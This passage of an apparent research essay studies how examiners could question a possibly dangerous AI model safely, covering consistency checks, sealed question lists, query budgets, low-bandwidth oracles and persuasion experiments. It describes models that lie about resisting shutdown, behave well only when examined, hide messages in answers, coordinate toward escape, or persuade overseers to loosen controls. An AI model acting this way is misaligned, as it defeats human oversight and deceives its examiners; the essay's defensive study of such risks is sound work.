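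*Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes both the check with three separate queries and a version that repairs the combined prompt. In the second version, one prover (the party making the claim) receives the clause and gives values for all three variables, while another receives just one of those variables and gives its value. The verifier checks that the clause holds and that the two provers agree on the variable they share. If the formula is unsatisfiable, at least one of the 300 possible pairings of a clause with one of its variables must fail, so each random pick has at least a 1 in 300 chance of exposing the claim. For a 95% chance of exposing it, the examiner would need about 900 picks, or 1,800 queries, which is twice as many queries as the first check needs.

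The only independence the check requires is that the runs can't affect one another. Cleve and colleagues let the provers agree on any strategy beforehand, and runs with the same weights can in effect do the same. This doesn't help a false claim, since the runs would have to agree on a satisfying assignment and none exists. Random answers don't help either, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, each of which fails at least one pick in 100. Noise from the batch is harmless for the same reason, unless the three runs share a batch in which one can affect another.

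A truthful model could fail if the formula has several satisfying assignments and the model answers x₁ from one and x₂ from another. The examiner can reduce this risk by asking for the assignment that comes first in alphabetical order, though finding it may be much harder than finding any satisfying assignment. A truthful model could also fail because of ordinary mistakes. If it gets 1 value in 100 wrong, it could fail up to about 3% of the picks, while a false claim with the best possible table fails only 1%. To tell the two apart, the examiner could plan from the start to ask for each value several times and take the majority. Occasional mistakes would mostly disappear, but the clause that the table cannot satisfy would keep failing. This multiplies the number of queries, which the cap may not allow.

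With only 100 clauses, she would do better to ask for the whole assignment in one query, since it covers at most 300 variables and a short program could check it. Random checks become worthwhile when the full answer would be too long to write down or read.

### What forgetting adds to a verifier's power

Complexity theorists have worked out the limits of such checks using a model with two parties: a verifier that can toss coins but has limited time, and a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier must accept true statements and reject false ones with high probability. Which statements the verifier can check depends on whether the prover can adapt its answers to earlier questions.

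With a single prover that remembers the conversation, the verifier can check exactly the statements in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. With an oracle, whose answer to each question is fixed in advance, the verifier can check everything in NEXP. This class contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long. For a question of 100 symbols, it could have 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than 10³⁰. The verifier asks the oracle for only a few places in the proof, chosen at random, as the examiner did with the clauses.

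Fortnow and colleagues linked a prover without memory to provers that cannot communicate. They proved that a verifier with an oracle can check the same statements as a verifier with several such provers, and that all of these statements lie in NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, then showed that two provers are enough to check every statement in NEXP. They explain the jump from PSPACE to NEXP by the "seemingly slight difference" that an oracle must fix its answers in advance. Most theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

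One step of the proof uses a second, separate prover instead of wiping the first one's memory. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the other. If the first prover shaped its answers to fit the conversation, it may contradict the second, which saw only one question. One round may have only a small chance of catching this, so the verifier repeats the process many times. Babai and colleagues add that the provers may talk to each other between rounds, but not during one. Information leaking from one round to the next would therefore damage this kind of test less than information leaking between the queries of a single round.

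Examiners can save queries by putting questions from many checks into one prompt, but the checks may then be less independent. If one check misses a false claim half the time, ten checks in ten separate rounds all miss it about once in a thousand. Ten checks packed into the same prompts may all miss it more often. Fortnow and colleagues once assumed, similarly, that several rounds run at the same time would work as independently as rounds run one after another. They later found that this was false and withdrew two claims that rested on it.

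These results describe what a verifier could check with an ideal prover. A real model does not have unlimited computing power, and it could not find the proof for most statements in NEXP. The theorems also require a claim so precise that every false version of it must break some rule the verifier can test, and few of the things an examiner wants to know about a dangerous model can be stated that precisely.

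### Consistency without truth

With ordinary language, the examiner can still look for contradictions between runs. She might ask in one run for the probability that a claim is true and in another for the probability that it is false, then check whether the two add up to one. Or she might return to the model from the three-week example, which argued that a flaw in the shutdown test made the results worthless. She could ask in separate runs what the flaw is, which results it affects and how somebody could confirm it. The answers should be consistent if the model is describing a real flaw, but they may well conflict if it makes the flaw up as it writes, because it has no access in one run to what it invented in another.

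A contradiction is weak evidence of lying unless the examiner knows how much a truthful model's answers vary. Recent work on nondeterminism gives some idea, since it largely involves asking models the same questions repeatedly. The 80 accounts of Feynman's life first differed over "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both correct, so a program that only compared wording would have wrongly flagged a contradiction. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, rounding also changed how many maths problems a model got right, so a change from a right answer to a wrong one isn't necessarily deceit. Examiners therefore need to include harmless questions of similar length and difficulty, to measure how often the model contradicts itself when it has no apparent reason to mislead them.

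Agreement between answers is harder to interpret. The 3-SAT check works because the examiner has the formula, which rules out every consistent set of false answers. She can similarly check a claim that a program runs correctly by running it, or check an account of an event against other records of it. But if she asks whether the model would resist being shut down, it can falsely answer "no" in every run without remembering its earlier answers or contradicting anything.

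The researcher can sometimes check what the model says about itself against what it does. In one run she describes a task and asks what the model would do, and in another she gives it the task. If the prediction is wrong, the model's account of itself is unreliable, at least for that task. If the prediction is right, she still knows only how the model behaves on tasks she can safely set. A model that behaves well whenever it is only being examined could predict this behaviour correctly every time.

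## Fixing the questions and capping their number

Even if the wipe works perfectly, an examiner's reactions to the model's answers can reach it through her next question. She can prevent this by fixing every question before she sees any answers. Scientists do something similar, called pre-registration, but usually to avoid changing their hypotheses or analyses to fit the results.

### Two reasons to register a study

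A scientist who pre-registers a study commits to its hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers otherwise confuse predicting a result with explaining it afterwards. For example, a researcher might predict that a treatment will improve health, measure five aspects of health, and decide after the fact that the one that improved was the one that mattered. If the treatment does nothing, and each measure has an independent 5% chance of appearing to improve, at least one will appear to improve about 23% of the time. The researcher can avoid this mistake by naming the measure in advance.

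The temptation to report only some results is greater with language models, because running another version of an experiment takes seconds. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether an initial number in a prompt pulls a model's estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher who reported only a few of them could have claimed any of these results.

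An examiner of a dangerous model also fixes her questions so that they don't show the model how she reacts to its answers. A study can serve either purpose without the other.

Suppose the examiners register the hypothesis that the model will argue against shutdown controls in more than half of twenty conversations. They also register the length of the conversations, the statistical test and how two other people will score the results. This prevents anyone from changing the hypothesis to fit the results, which is what scientists want from pre-registration. But if the interviewer then talks freely with the model, everything she writes shows it how she took its last answer.

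Suppose researchers fix two hundred questions and wipe the context after each one, but register no hypothesis. They notice that eleven answers are oddly hostile to audits and write a paper about that hostility. The model received no information about its readers, but people who search two hundred answers for a pattern will nearly always find one, and this one may be due to chance.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) strictly pre-registered the tests but did not keep each model's answers separate from one another. Zhang asked three models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, including one where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. Zhang locked the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before the runs, and used a fresh session for each of the four stages. But software passed the model's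 answer from each stage to the next, so its first answer could affect its fourth. No person commented between stages, so a trial amounts to one scripted query in four parts.

Researchers still dispute how much pre-registration helps science. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not. They expected the pre-registered studies to report fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. Vaccaro wrongly cites this comparison as evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require pre-registration.

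The case for closing the feedback path rests on what the model receives, not on how researchers behave, so this dispute doesn't affect it. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering a prediction from registering an analysis plan. An examiner who only wants to hide her reactions needs neither, but she has to fix the exact text of every query in advance.

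### How to seal a list

A workable procedure has six steps.

1. The examiners write the questions and the scoring rules. They try out the wording on an ordinary model, never on the one they are going to study.
2. Reviewers who will not read the answers look for questions that are ambiguous or that give away what the examiners hope to hear. They also look for important questions that are missing.
3. The examiners put the questions, rules and settings into one file, add a long random string, and publish the file's cryptographic hash through an outside registry.
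4. A program draws the order of the queries at random.
5. A program runs every query, wipes the context after each one, and stores the answers in encrypted form. It checks that none is missing or too long, but nobody reads them.
6. After the last query, the examiners open the answers. They publish the original file so that anyone can recompute the hash, or show it to an auditor if they want to keep it out of future training data.

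A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an examiner who has published a file's hash can't replace the file without others being able to tell.

*Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* compares this kind of commitment to a locked box that the sender hands over now and opens later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment must be "binding", so the sender can't change the contents, and "hiding", so nobody can learn them early.

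A plain hash may fail to hide a file that people can guess. In an example from *Komitments*, Bob wants to prove later that he already knew that "Konrad is an enemy agent". If he publishes the hash of that sentence, Alice can hash the same sentence with every name she can think of until she finds a match. Adding a long random string before hashing makes this infeasible. Examiners could have the same problem if they chose twenty questions from a published bank of twenty-five. If the rest of the file were public, a computer could quickly try all 53,130 possible selections.

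The hash doesn't show what happened before it was published. The examiners might have asked the model five hundred questions and registered only the two hundred that gave the best results. Vaccaro's template therefore calls for researchers to disclose their trial runs, but they could lie. With a dangerous model, trial runs would also be unprotected conversations, so someone other than the examiners should log every query it receives. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids the problem by registering its protocol on 25 March 2026 and testing it on models released afterwards. An examiner could likewise register her list before the dangerous model exists, as the 2012 oracle proposal recommended.

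Asking the questions in random order makes no difference if the memory wipe is perfect. If the wipe fails, and the list includes several copies of each question scattered through the run, a leak from one query to the next will affect a random mix of answers instead of always affecting the same question.

Waiting to read the answers until every question has been asked makes it easier for the examiner to keep to the list. If she reads something alarming partway through, she will want to add a question or repeat one. The wait is only a precaution, because reading early can't affect later answers if the list stays the same.

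The file should also contain a rule for departures from the plan, because machines break and people make mistakes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) allowed one change of graphics card and driver before a certain point and required the run to stop if there was another. Its plan also stated that a recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only", and the study later had to apply this rule. An examiner worried about feedback mainly needs to know whether anyone had read an answer when the deviation happened, since replacing a broken card before then can't be a reaction to the model.

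### What to fix besides the wording

The plan must state how many times the model will answer each question, since its answers may differ each time. Suppose 5% of its answers to one question contain a false argument that would convince the examiner. If she asks once, she has a 5% chance of reading that argument. If she keeps asking until an answer convinces her, up to twenty times, the chance is about 64%. The model learns nothing from the repeated questions, because it sees the same words in a fresh context each time, but she is still selecting an answer by whether it convinces her.

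In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) suggest a suitable rule for a sealed exam in which language models compete. The organisers either make the models answer without randomness or fix the number of runs, and they allow no retries except one after a temporary technical fault. If they find a scoring mistake, they correct it and run every entry again. Examiners of a dangerous model should instead rescore the stored answers, because a second run would give them another set of answers to read.

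Vaccaro's template covers many other settings, including the exact version of the model, how it samples text, how long it may run and whether it has memory. It also requires researchers to decide beforehand how to treat refusals. If a model refuses 30 of 200 questions, the examiners can exclude the refusals, count them as answers or try again. Each choice may give a different result, and examiners who choose after seeing the refusals may already know which result they prefer. Nosek and colleagues describe the same problem in a study of infants, where some fall asleep and the registered plan doesn't mention that possibility.

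For safety, the examiners should be free to stop before they reach the cap but never to go beyond it. A monitoring program can end the run if the model tries to reach a network, and a person reading the answers afterwards can stop if they start to trouble her. But Nosek and colleagues warn that a researcher who looks at results before deciding whether to collect more data is more likely to be misled. The same applies to deciding whether to read more answers, so the examiners should report how many they left unread.

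Finally, the plan should name who reads which answers. With a hundred answers and five readers, each reader could take twenty, and the person who decides about the model's controls could see only the readers' scores. No reader would then be exposed to all of the model's arguments, but none could easily spot a pattern across all hundred answers.

Examiners can also have software read the answers first. In Zhang's study, a Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer, including those that Claude and GPT models had written. In rounds where the two judges disagreed on more than 25% of the answers, a person reviewed the disagreements. Using model judges would spare examiners a lot of reading, but Zhang found that judges reliable on one invented world were not necessarily reliable on another. A judge's written comments can also repeat a persuasive argument from an answer, so it is safer to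 show people only the scores.

### Why a fixed list can still surprise the model

A list of questions can be fixed without being predictable to the model. An examiner can freeze the model's weights first and then use a secret random number to choose the questions. The weights can't contain her selection because she made it after training ended.

*MedPhysBench* (2026) tests calculations in medical physics with 1,200 items that a program generates from a secret 32-byte key. The developers have published a hash that commits them to those items. Anyone can practise on a separate set and learn what the questions are like, but not which numbers the test will contain. If the test items leak, a new key produces a new set. Cruz and Aji, who aim for "surprise in content, predictability in rules", would also hide the types of task but publish the format, the length limits and how they will report scores.

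An examiner who checks a model's claims at random relies on the model not knowing what she will check. In the 3-SAT test, a model that knew which clauses she had picked could satisfy those and leave another unsatisfied. A developer who knew the questions could also train the model to answer them reassuringly. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an evaluation that kept the questions secret from the developer and the model's weights secret from the evaluators. It ran in a protected computing environment with a hash that covered the weights and the surrounding software. If the model altered either, the hash would no longer match and the run would stop. The hash would also help an examiner confirm that she was still questioning the same frozen model.

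### Safe questions

Yampolskiy also restricted what people may ask. In his protocol for confining a superintelligent AI, a question is safe if a person could find the answer without the AI's help. His example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. She thinks both are equally likely to work, so she asks the AI which to try first. The AI answers with a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and she could have made the same choice by tossing a coin. Yampolskiy argued that the AI would speed up her progress without changing the outcome. He also suggested that a group of experts review each question.

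The example is less safe than it looks. The two cures look equally promising to the scientist, but the AI may be able to predict which one works, and three years make a large difference to patients. If its advice turns out well many times in a row, people may also start to trust it and gradually relax the restrictions.

The restriction also limits what anyone can learn. It is hard to think of many interesting questions that have two equally likely answers and that people could settle on their own. People would most want a superintelligence for the questions they can't answer without it.

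An examiner has more use for safe questions than the scientist does, because she wants to learn about the model and not about cancer. If she sets a maths problem that she has already solved, the model's answer shows her whether it can solve such problems. She could also relax Yampolskiy's condition and include problems that people can't solve but whose answers they can check. For example, she may be unable to factor a very large number, but she can multiply the model's proposed factors to check them. Neither kind of question will show her what the model intends, because she can't check what it says about its intentions.

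### The arithmetic of a query budget

A query budget caps the number of questions and the length of the answers. An answer that the model chooses from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. This is one bit for a yes/no answer, so 100 yes/no answers carry at most 100 bits.

Written answers can carry far more information. Suppose each answer can be 500 tokens long and the model chooses every token from a vocabulary of 131,072. Since 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each token carries at most 17 bits, and a hundred answers carry at most 100 × 500 × 17 = 850,000 bits. Readable prose uses only a small part of this capacity, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. But the hundred answers still have room for 50,000 tokens, or about 37,000 words of argument.

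The count must include everything the examiners see. If they read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, that reasoning counts toward the limit too. Response times can also carry information. If the examiners can tell a thousand response times apart, the timing of a yes/no answer can add nearly ten bits. They can prevent this by keeping the times out of the files they read.

The budget also limits the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. The chance that at least one of n answers does harm is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 answers and 63% for 1,000.

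Answers from the same weights are unlikely to be independent, but however they are related, the chance that at least one does harm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, the sum is 10% for 100 answers and 100% for 1,000, at which point it no longer limits the risk. The actual risk could be much lower than the sum. If one model in a thousand wrote only harmful answers and the others wrote none, an examiner with a randomly chosen model would face a risk of 0.1% however many answers she read.

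The sum leaves out harm that answers cause only in combination. A hundred answers contain 4,950 pairs, and a thousand contain 499,500, about a hundred times as many. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm that neither answer would cause alone, the pairs would add at most about 0.5 percentage points to the risk for a hundred answers and about 50 for a thousand. Groups of three or more answers could add further risk.

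### The low-bandwidth Oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose limiting what an oracle can output. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, prefers escape to anything else, and has at least one possible output that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can't produce that output because it has to choose from a list L of answers that people have judged safe. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, its designers could estimate the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. K is hard to estimate because it depends on who reads the message and how much information the oracle has about them.

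The second requirement concerns reward, the score that the oracle tries to maximise. In one example, L is a list of companies and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward for choosing company o is:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The episode then ends, and the oracle must maximize only the reward within that episode. If it also tried to maximize rewards in later episodes, it might give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead to its release.

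The same problem can arise with two oracles. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Some of these may be dangerous even though each half is safe, just as bleach and ammonia may be safe to use separately but produce a toxic gas when mixed. If the users can't judge the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and both can gain from the result.

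Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the second. This works only for questions that people can split into parts and check one part at a time.

An examiner can use the same list of permitted answers, but she can't apply the rule about reward, because a model whose training is over receives no reward during the study. Wiping the model's memory also doesn't remove any long-term goal that training gave it.

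The examiner can adapt the remedy so that she doesn't react to one answer before the model gives the next. She puts both questions on the fixed list, and the model answers both. A program then checks the first answer, and she sees the second only if the first passes. The model can't tell whether anyone read either answer. This works only for questions whose parts a program can check, which again rules out most questions about what the model intends.

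Capping the number of answers reduces how much of the model's writing the examiner reads and how many chances it has to do harm, but it doesn't make any one answer less dangerous. A single 500-token answer can carry 8,500 bits, 85 times as much as a hundred yes/no answers combined. If one page of argument is enough to make her loosen a control, a smaller cap makes her less likely to read that page but doesn't protect her if she does.

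## How much persuasion depends on conversation

Restricting feedback can remove only the part of a model's influence that depends on its reader's reactions. Nobody has measured how large that part is for a dangerous model and its examiners, but several experiments on members of the public have compared a conversation with a single fixed message.

### A conversation or a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons as part of three online experiments in the UK, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They count 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 different people because some took part more than once. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted about it with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5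 and Grok 3, and the statements covered 707 issues. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories or giving many facts. The chats lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The effect of a chat is the difference in average final rating between the people who had one and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

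Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation with the model. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's message moved the average rating by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it 2.94 points more than its message did. GPT-4.5's message moved the rating by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it 3.60 points more. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

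These numbers give a rough answer to how much the restrictions could remove. Let E be the effect of a conversation and s the fraction of it that a single message keeps. The message then has an effect of sE, and replacing the conversation with the message removes (1 − s)E. For the two models:

GPT-4o: s = 6.1 / (6.1 + 2.94) ≈ 0.67, so 1 − s ≈ 0.33

GPT-4.5: s = 6.9 / (6.9 + 3.60) ≈ 0.66, so 1 − s ≈ 0.34

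The paper also describes GPT-4o as 41% more persuasive in conversation, which would make s about 0.71, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. By either figure, a single message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Blocking feedback could probably remove at most a third of the average effect of conversations like these. Besides allowing feedback, a seven-turn chat contains more text than a 200-word message, takes longer, and makes the participant write. An examiner under the full protocol may still read hundreds of answers, many longer than 200 words. If the extra text accounts for some of the third, blocking feedback alone removes less.

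Other trials found a smaller difference or none. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could shift Americans away from their existing views, with 1,862 participants on immigration and 1,819 on how teachers' own politics should figure in the classroom. Participants read a general message, read a message tailored to their personal details, or had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Most of these moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. In one kind of conversation, GPT-4 argued directly, which worked about as well as the single general message. In the other, a "motivational interview", it asked questions and responded to the replies but offered no arguments of its own. The interview depended most on the participant's reactions, yet it was often the least persuasive and had no significant effect on immigration views.

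Argyle and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, although the latter present the two as a sharp contrast. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could detect a difference between treatments if it was larger than about 1.5 points. If conversation accounted for a third of a 4-point effect, the difference would be only 1.3 points, which they could easily have missed.

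Conversation also made little difference in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, a 2025 randomised trial of 915 American adults who had never completed screening for bowel cancer. A single AI message and a chatbot each raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 to 13.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. The message and the chatbot did not differ significantly, although people spent about three minutes longer with the chatbot.

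There is little other evidence. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared prewritten paragraphs with live chats, but with only 50 people in each group it could not reliably detect a difference of three points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that passed its screening, counting both single messages and conversations. The share of persuasion that depends on conversation is therefore between almost nothing and about a third, and the largest experiment supports the higher figure.

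### Personal details, facts and length

If conversation helps because the model learns about its reader, giving the model personal details in advance should help too. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and politics. This added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. But models without these details could still learn from the participant's replies, so the result shows only that advance information adds little to a conversation. Argyle and colleagues' single messages avoid this problem because the reader never replied, and the tailored message still did about as well as the general one.

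Facts made more difference. In the 2025 experiments, telling models to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, and these moved opinions by 15.9 points on average. They contained about 22 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive.

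A model can put many facts into a single answer without knowing how the reader reacts. This suggests that much of what makes a model persuasive would remain even if its memory were wiped and the questions were fixed in advance.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length while keeping the conversation. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and used more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI moved political opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI also outperformed professional fundraisers for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared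 with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

In one experiment, the researchers made some of the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters'. The average reply fell from 294 words to 55, and the delay rose from under a second to 92 seconds. The number of turns hardly changed (6.4 instead of 6.5), so the model still saw how people responded. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or 30%, from about 13.9. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

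Shortening the text while keeping the feedback reduced persuasion almost as much as removing the whole conversation did in the 2025 experiments. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, and an examiner who reads stored answers can take as long as she likes. The two reductions also can't be added up to 63%, because a single message is both short and free of feedback. There was no single-message group in 2026, so s is unknown for these newer models.

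### Why examiners may respond differently

The participants were members of the public taking paid surveys, whereas an examiner expects manipulation, knows the subject and can ask a colleague to check a claim. This should make her harder to persuade, but conversation could account for either more or less of the effect. If she dismisses standard arguments at once, a model may need her objections to find one that works, which would make s smaller. If she refuses to argue but takes a technical report seriously, a single answer may persuade her nearly as much as a conversation could.

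Knowing that an answer comes from an AI may not make an examiner much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Their own participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An examiner with time and reference books should do better, at least on claims she can check.

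The topics were also political, and many people have heard the main arguments about immigration or taxation before, whereas an examiner may never have thought about a particular flaw in a shutdown test. If the flaw is real, she could be right to change her mind. The experiments measure movement towards a position the researchers chose, whether or not it is correct, so they don't separate good persuasion from bad.

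In most of these experiments, the models had no goal of their own and argued because researchers told them to. A model with its own goal could choose the subject, hide that goal, and be helpful for a week before trying to persuade anyone. This might make a long series of conversations much more effective than a seven-turn conversation about tax. The calculation above covers only conversations as short as those in the experiments. A model can also influence people without having a goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade.

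Persuasion doesn't necessarily keep increasing as a conversation gets longer. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked how often people changed their position at each turn of a debate with a model. Changes became rarer as the debate went on, and from the twenty-first turn people mostly kept the view they had. But this was one debate on one question, whereas the three-week examiner returns every day to a model that can try a different approach.

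More capable models could depend on feedback more, if they can detect and use hesitation that weaker models would miss, or less, if their general knowledge of people lets them write the right argument on the first try. The share of persuasion that depended on conversation was almost the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but two models are too few to show a trend.

A model can also learn from other people's reactions before an examiner questions it. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, but only about 0.63 to that of commercial ones. Someone could use the same method to choose a message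 for a reader who will see only one, and wiping the model's memory would not prevent this.

Finally, all these figures are averages, but the danger is that one particular examiner loosens a control, so reducing average persuasion by a third may not reduce the risk by a third. Suppose, as an invented example, that a conversation raises examiners' support for loosening a control by 10 points on average and a single message raises it by 6.7, both with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 10. If an examiner acts only when her support has risen by at least 30 points, about 2.3% would act after a conversation and 1.0% after a message, so the number of loosened controls would fall by more than half. If a rise of 5 points were enough, the number would fall by less than a fifth.

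### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, ran the role-plays that Armstrong cited in his warning about boxed AIs. Yudkowsky played the AI and, using only argument, tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let the AI out, which meant giving it full access to the outside world. The gatekeeper earned $10 for keeping the AI in. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that Yudkowsky got out in three of five games.

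The gatekeepers were better stand-ins for examiners than the survey participants in one respect, because they knew exactly what the other player wanted and that their job was to refuse. Some of them still gave in, which is a reason not to rely on a warning alone, but this evidence is anecdotal. With five games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also playing a game with a human, and losing cost them $10 and released no real AI. Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell whether he adapted his case to each gatekeeper or used an argument he could have written down beforehand.

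That last question is the one that matters for the protocol, but the role-plays can't answer it because none of them limited the AI player to a single message. A new experiment could have half the gatekeepers talk to the AI player and the other half decide after reading one letter. If 60% gave in after a conversation and 40% after a letter, it would take roughly a hundred games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

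### Answers that come true because people read them

An answer can change events without persuading anyone of anything false. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 10%, funding and effort fall, and the chance really is 10%. If it announces 90%, everyone works harder, and the chance really is 90%. Either answer would be accurate, so the oracle's choice between them determines the company's chance of success.

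In general, let B be the event, A whatever the question takes as given, and p the probability that the oracle announces. The answer remains correct after people have read it if:

P(B | A, answer = p) = p

Several values of p often satisfy this. Heitzig objects to the oracle choosing among several correct answers, because a capable system could use that choice to bring about the outcome it prefers. He does not object to the oracle having influence, since people ask questions in order to act on the answers.

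An examiner might ask the model how likely her laboratory is to abandon its shutdown test within a year. If the model answers 90%, her colleagues may stop maintaining the test, and the laboratory may then drop it. If it answers 10%, they may keep improving the test. In either case the forecast would look accurate after a year, so checking the model's record would not reveal that it could choose between the two outcomes. The model could influence the laboratory this way with a single answer, without learning how anyone reacted.

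One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig points out that somebody does read it, so the answer describes a world that doesn't exist. This is a serious drawback for the founder, who needs a usable forecast, but it matters less to an examiner who is only testing the model. The examiner can even make the assumption true by keeping the answer sealed until the year is over. Then it can't affect what her colleagues do, though she has to wait a year to read it.

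Heitzig's remedy is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities under a rule that leaves it no choice. Suppose the laboratory would abandon the test with a probability of 30% if the oracle gave no answer, and 30% + 0.5p if the staff read and believed the figure p. If the staff believe 30%, the true figure becomes 45%. If they believe 45%, it becomes 52.5%, and the sequence continues towards 60%, where the announced and true figures agree. The oracle would report the whole range from 30% to 60%. Whichever figure in the range the staff believe, the true probability stays within the range, and no narrower range that includes 30% has this property.

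Even with an honest oracle, if there are several self-fulfilling answers, as in the start-up example, the rule's smallest set may include only those near the starting point, so Heitzig also proposes a larger set that includes them all. A dangerous model poses a more basic problem, because the range depends on its estimates of how people would react to each possible answer. Examiners can't check the estimates for answers the model never gave, so it could misreport them to bring about a particular outcome. It is safer for examiners to leave forecasts about their own decisions off the list.

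### One reader and many answers

The experiments on persuasion mostly measure the effect of one conversation about one issue, but an examiner may read two hundred answers that all repeat the same point. She remembers them even though the model doesn't, so their effects on her can add up.

How much persuasive effects add up depends partly on how quickly each one fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, roughly the first-month loss in the 2025 experiments, only about 1% would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. So an effect seems to fade quickly at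 first and then leave a small part that lasts, although the two follow-ups involved different models and different people.

If twenty answers each left a lasting change of 1.9 points and the changes added up, they would move an examiner by 38 points. They probably wouldn't add up fully, since hearing an argument for the twentieth time is unlikely to have the same effect as hearing it for the first. Twenty different arguments for the same conclusion might come closer to that total. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and Argyle and colleagues don't know what repeated exposure would do either.

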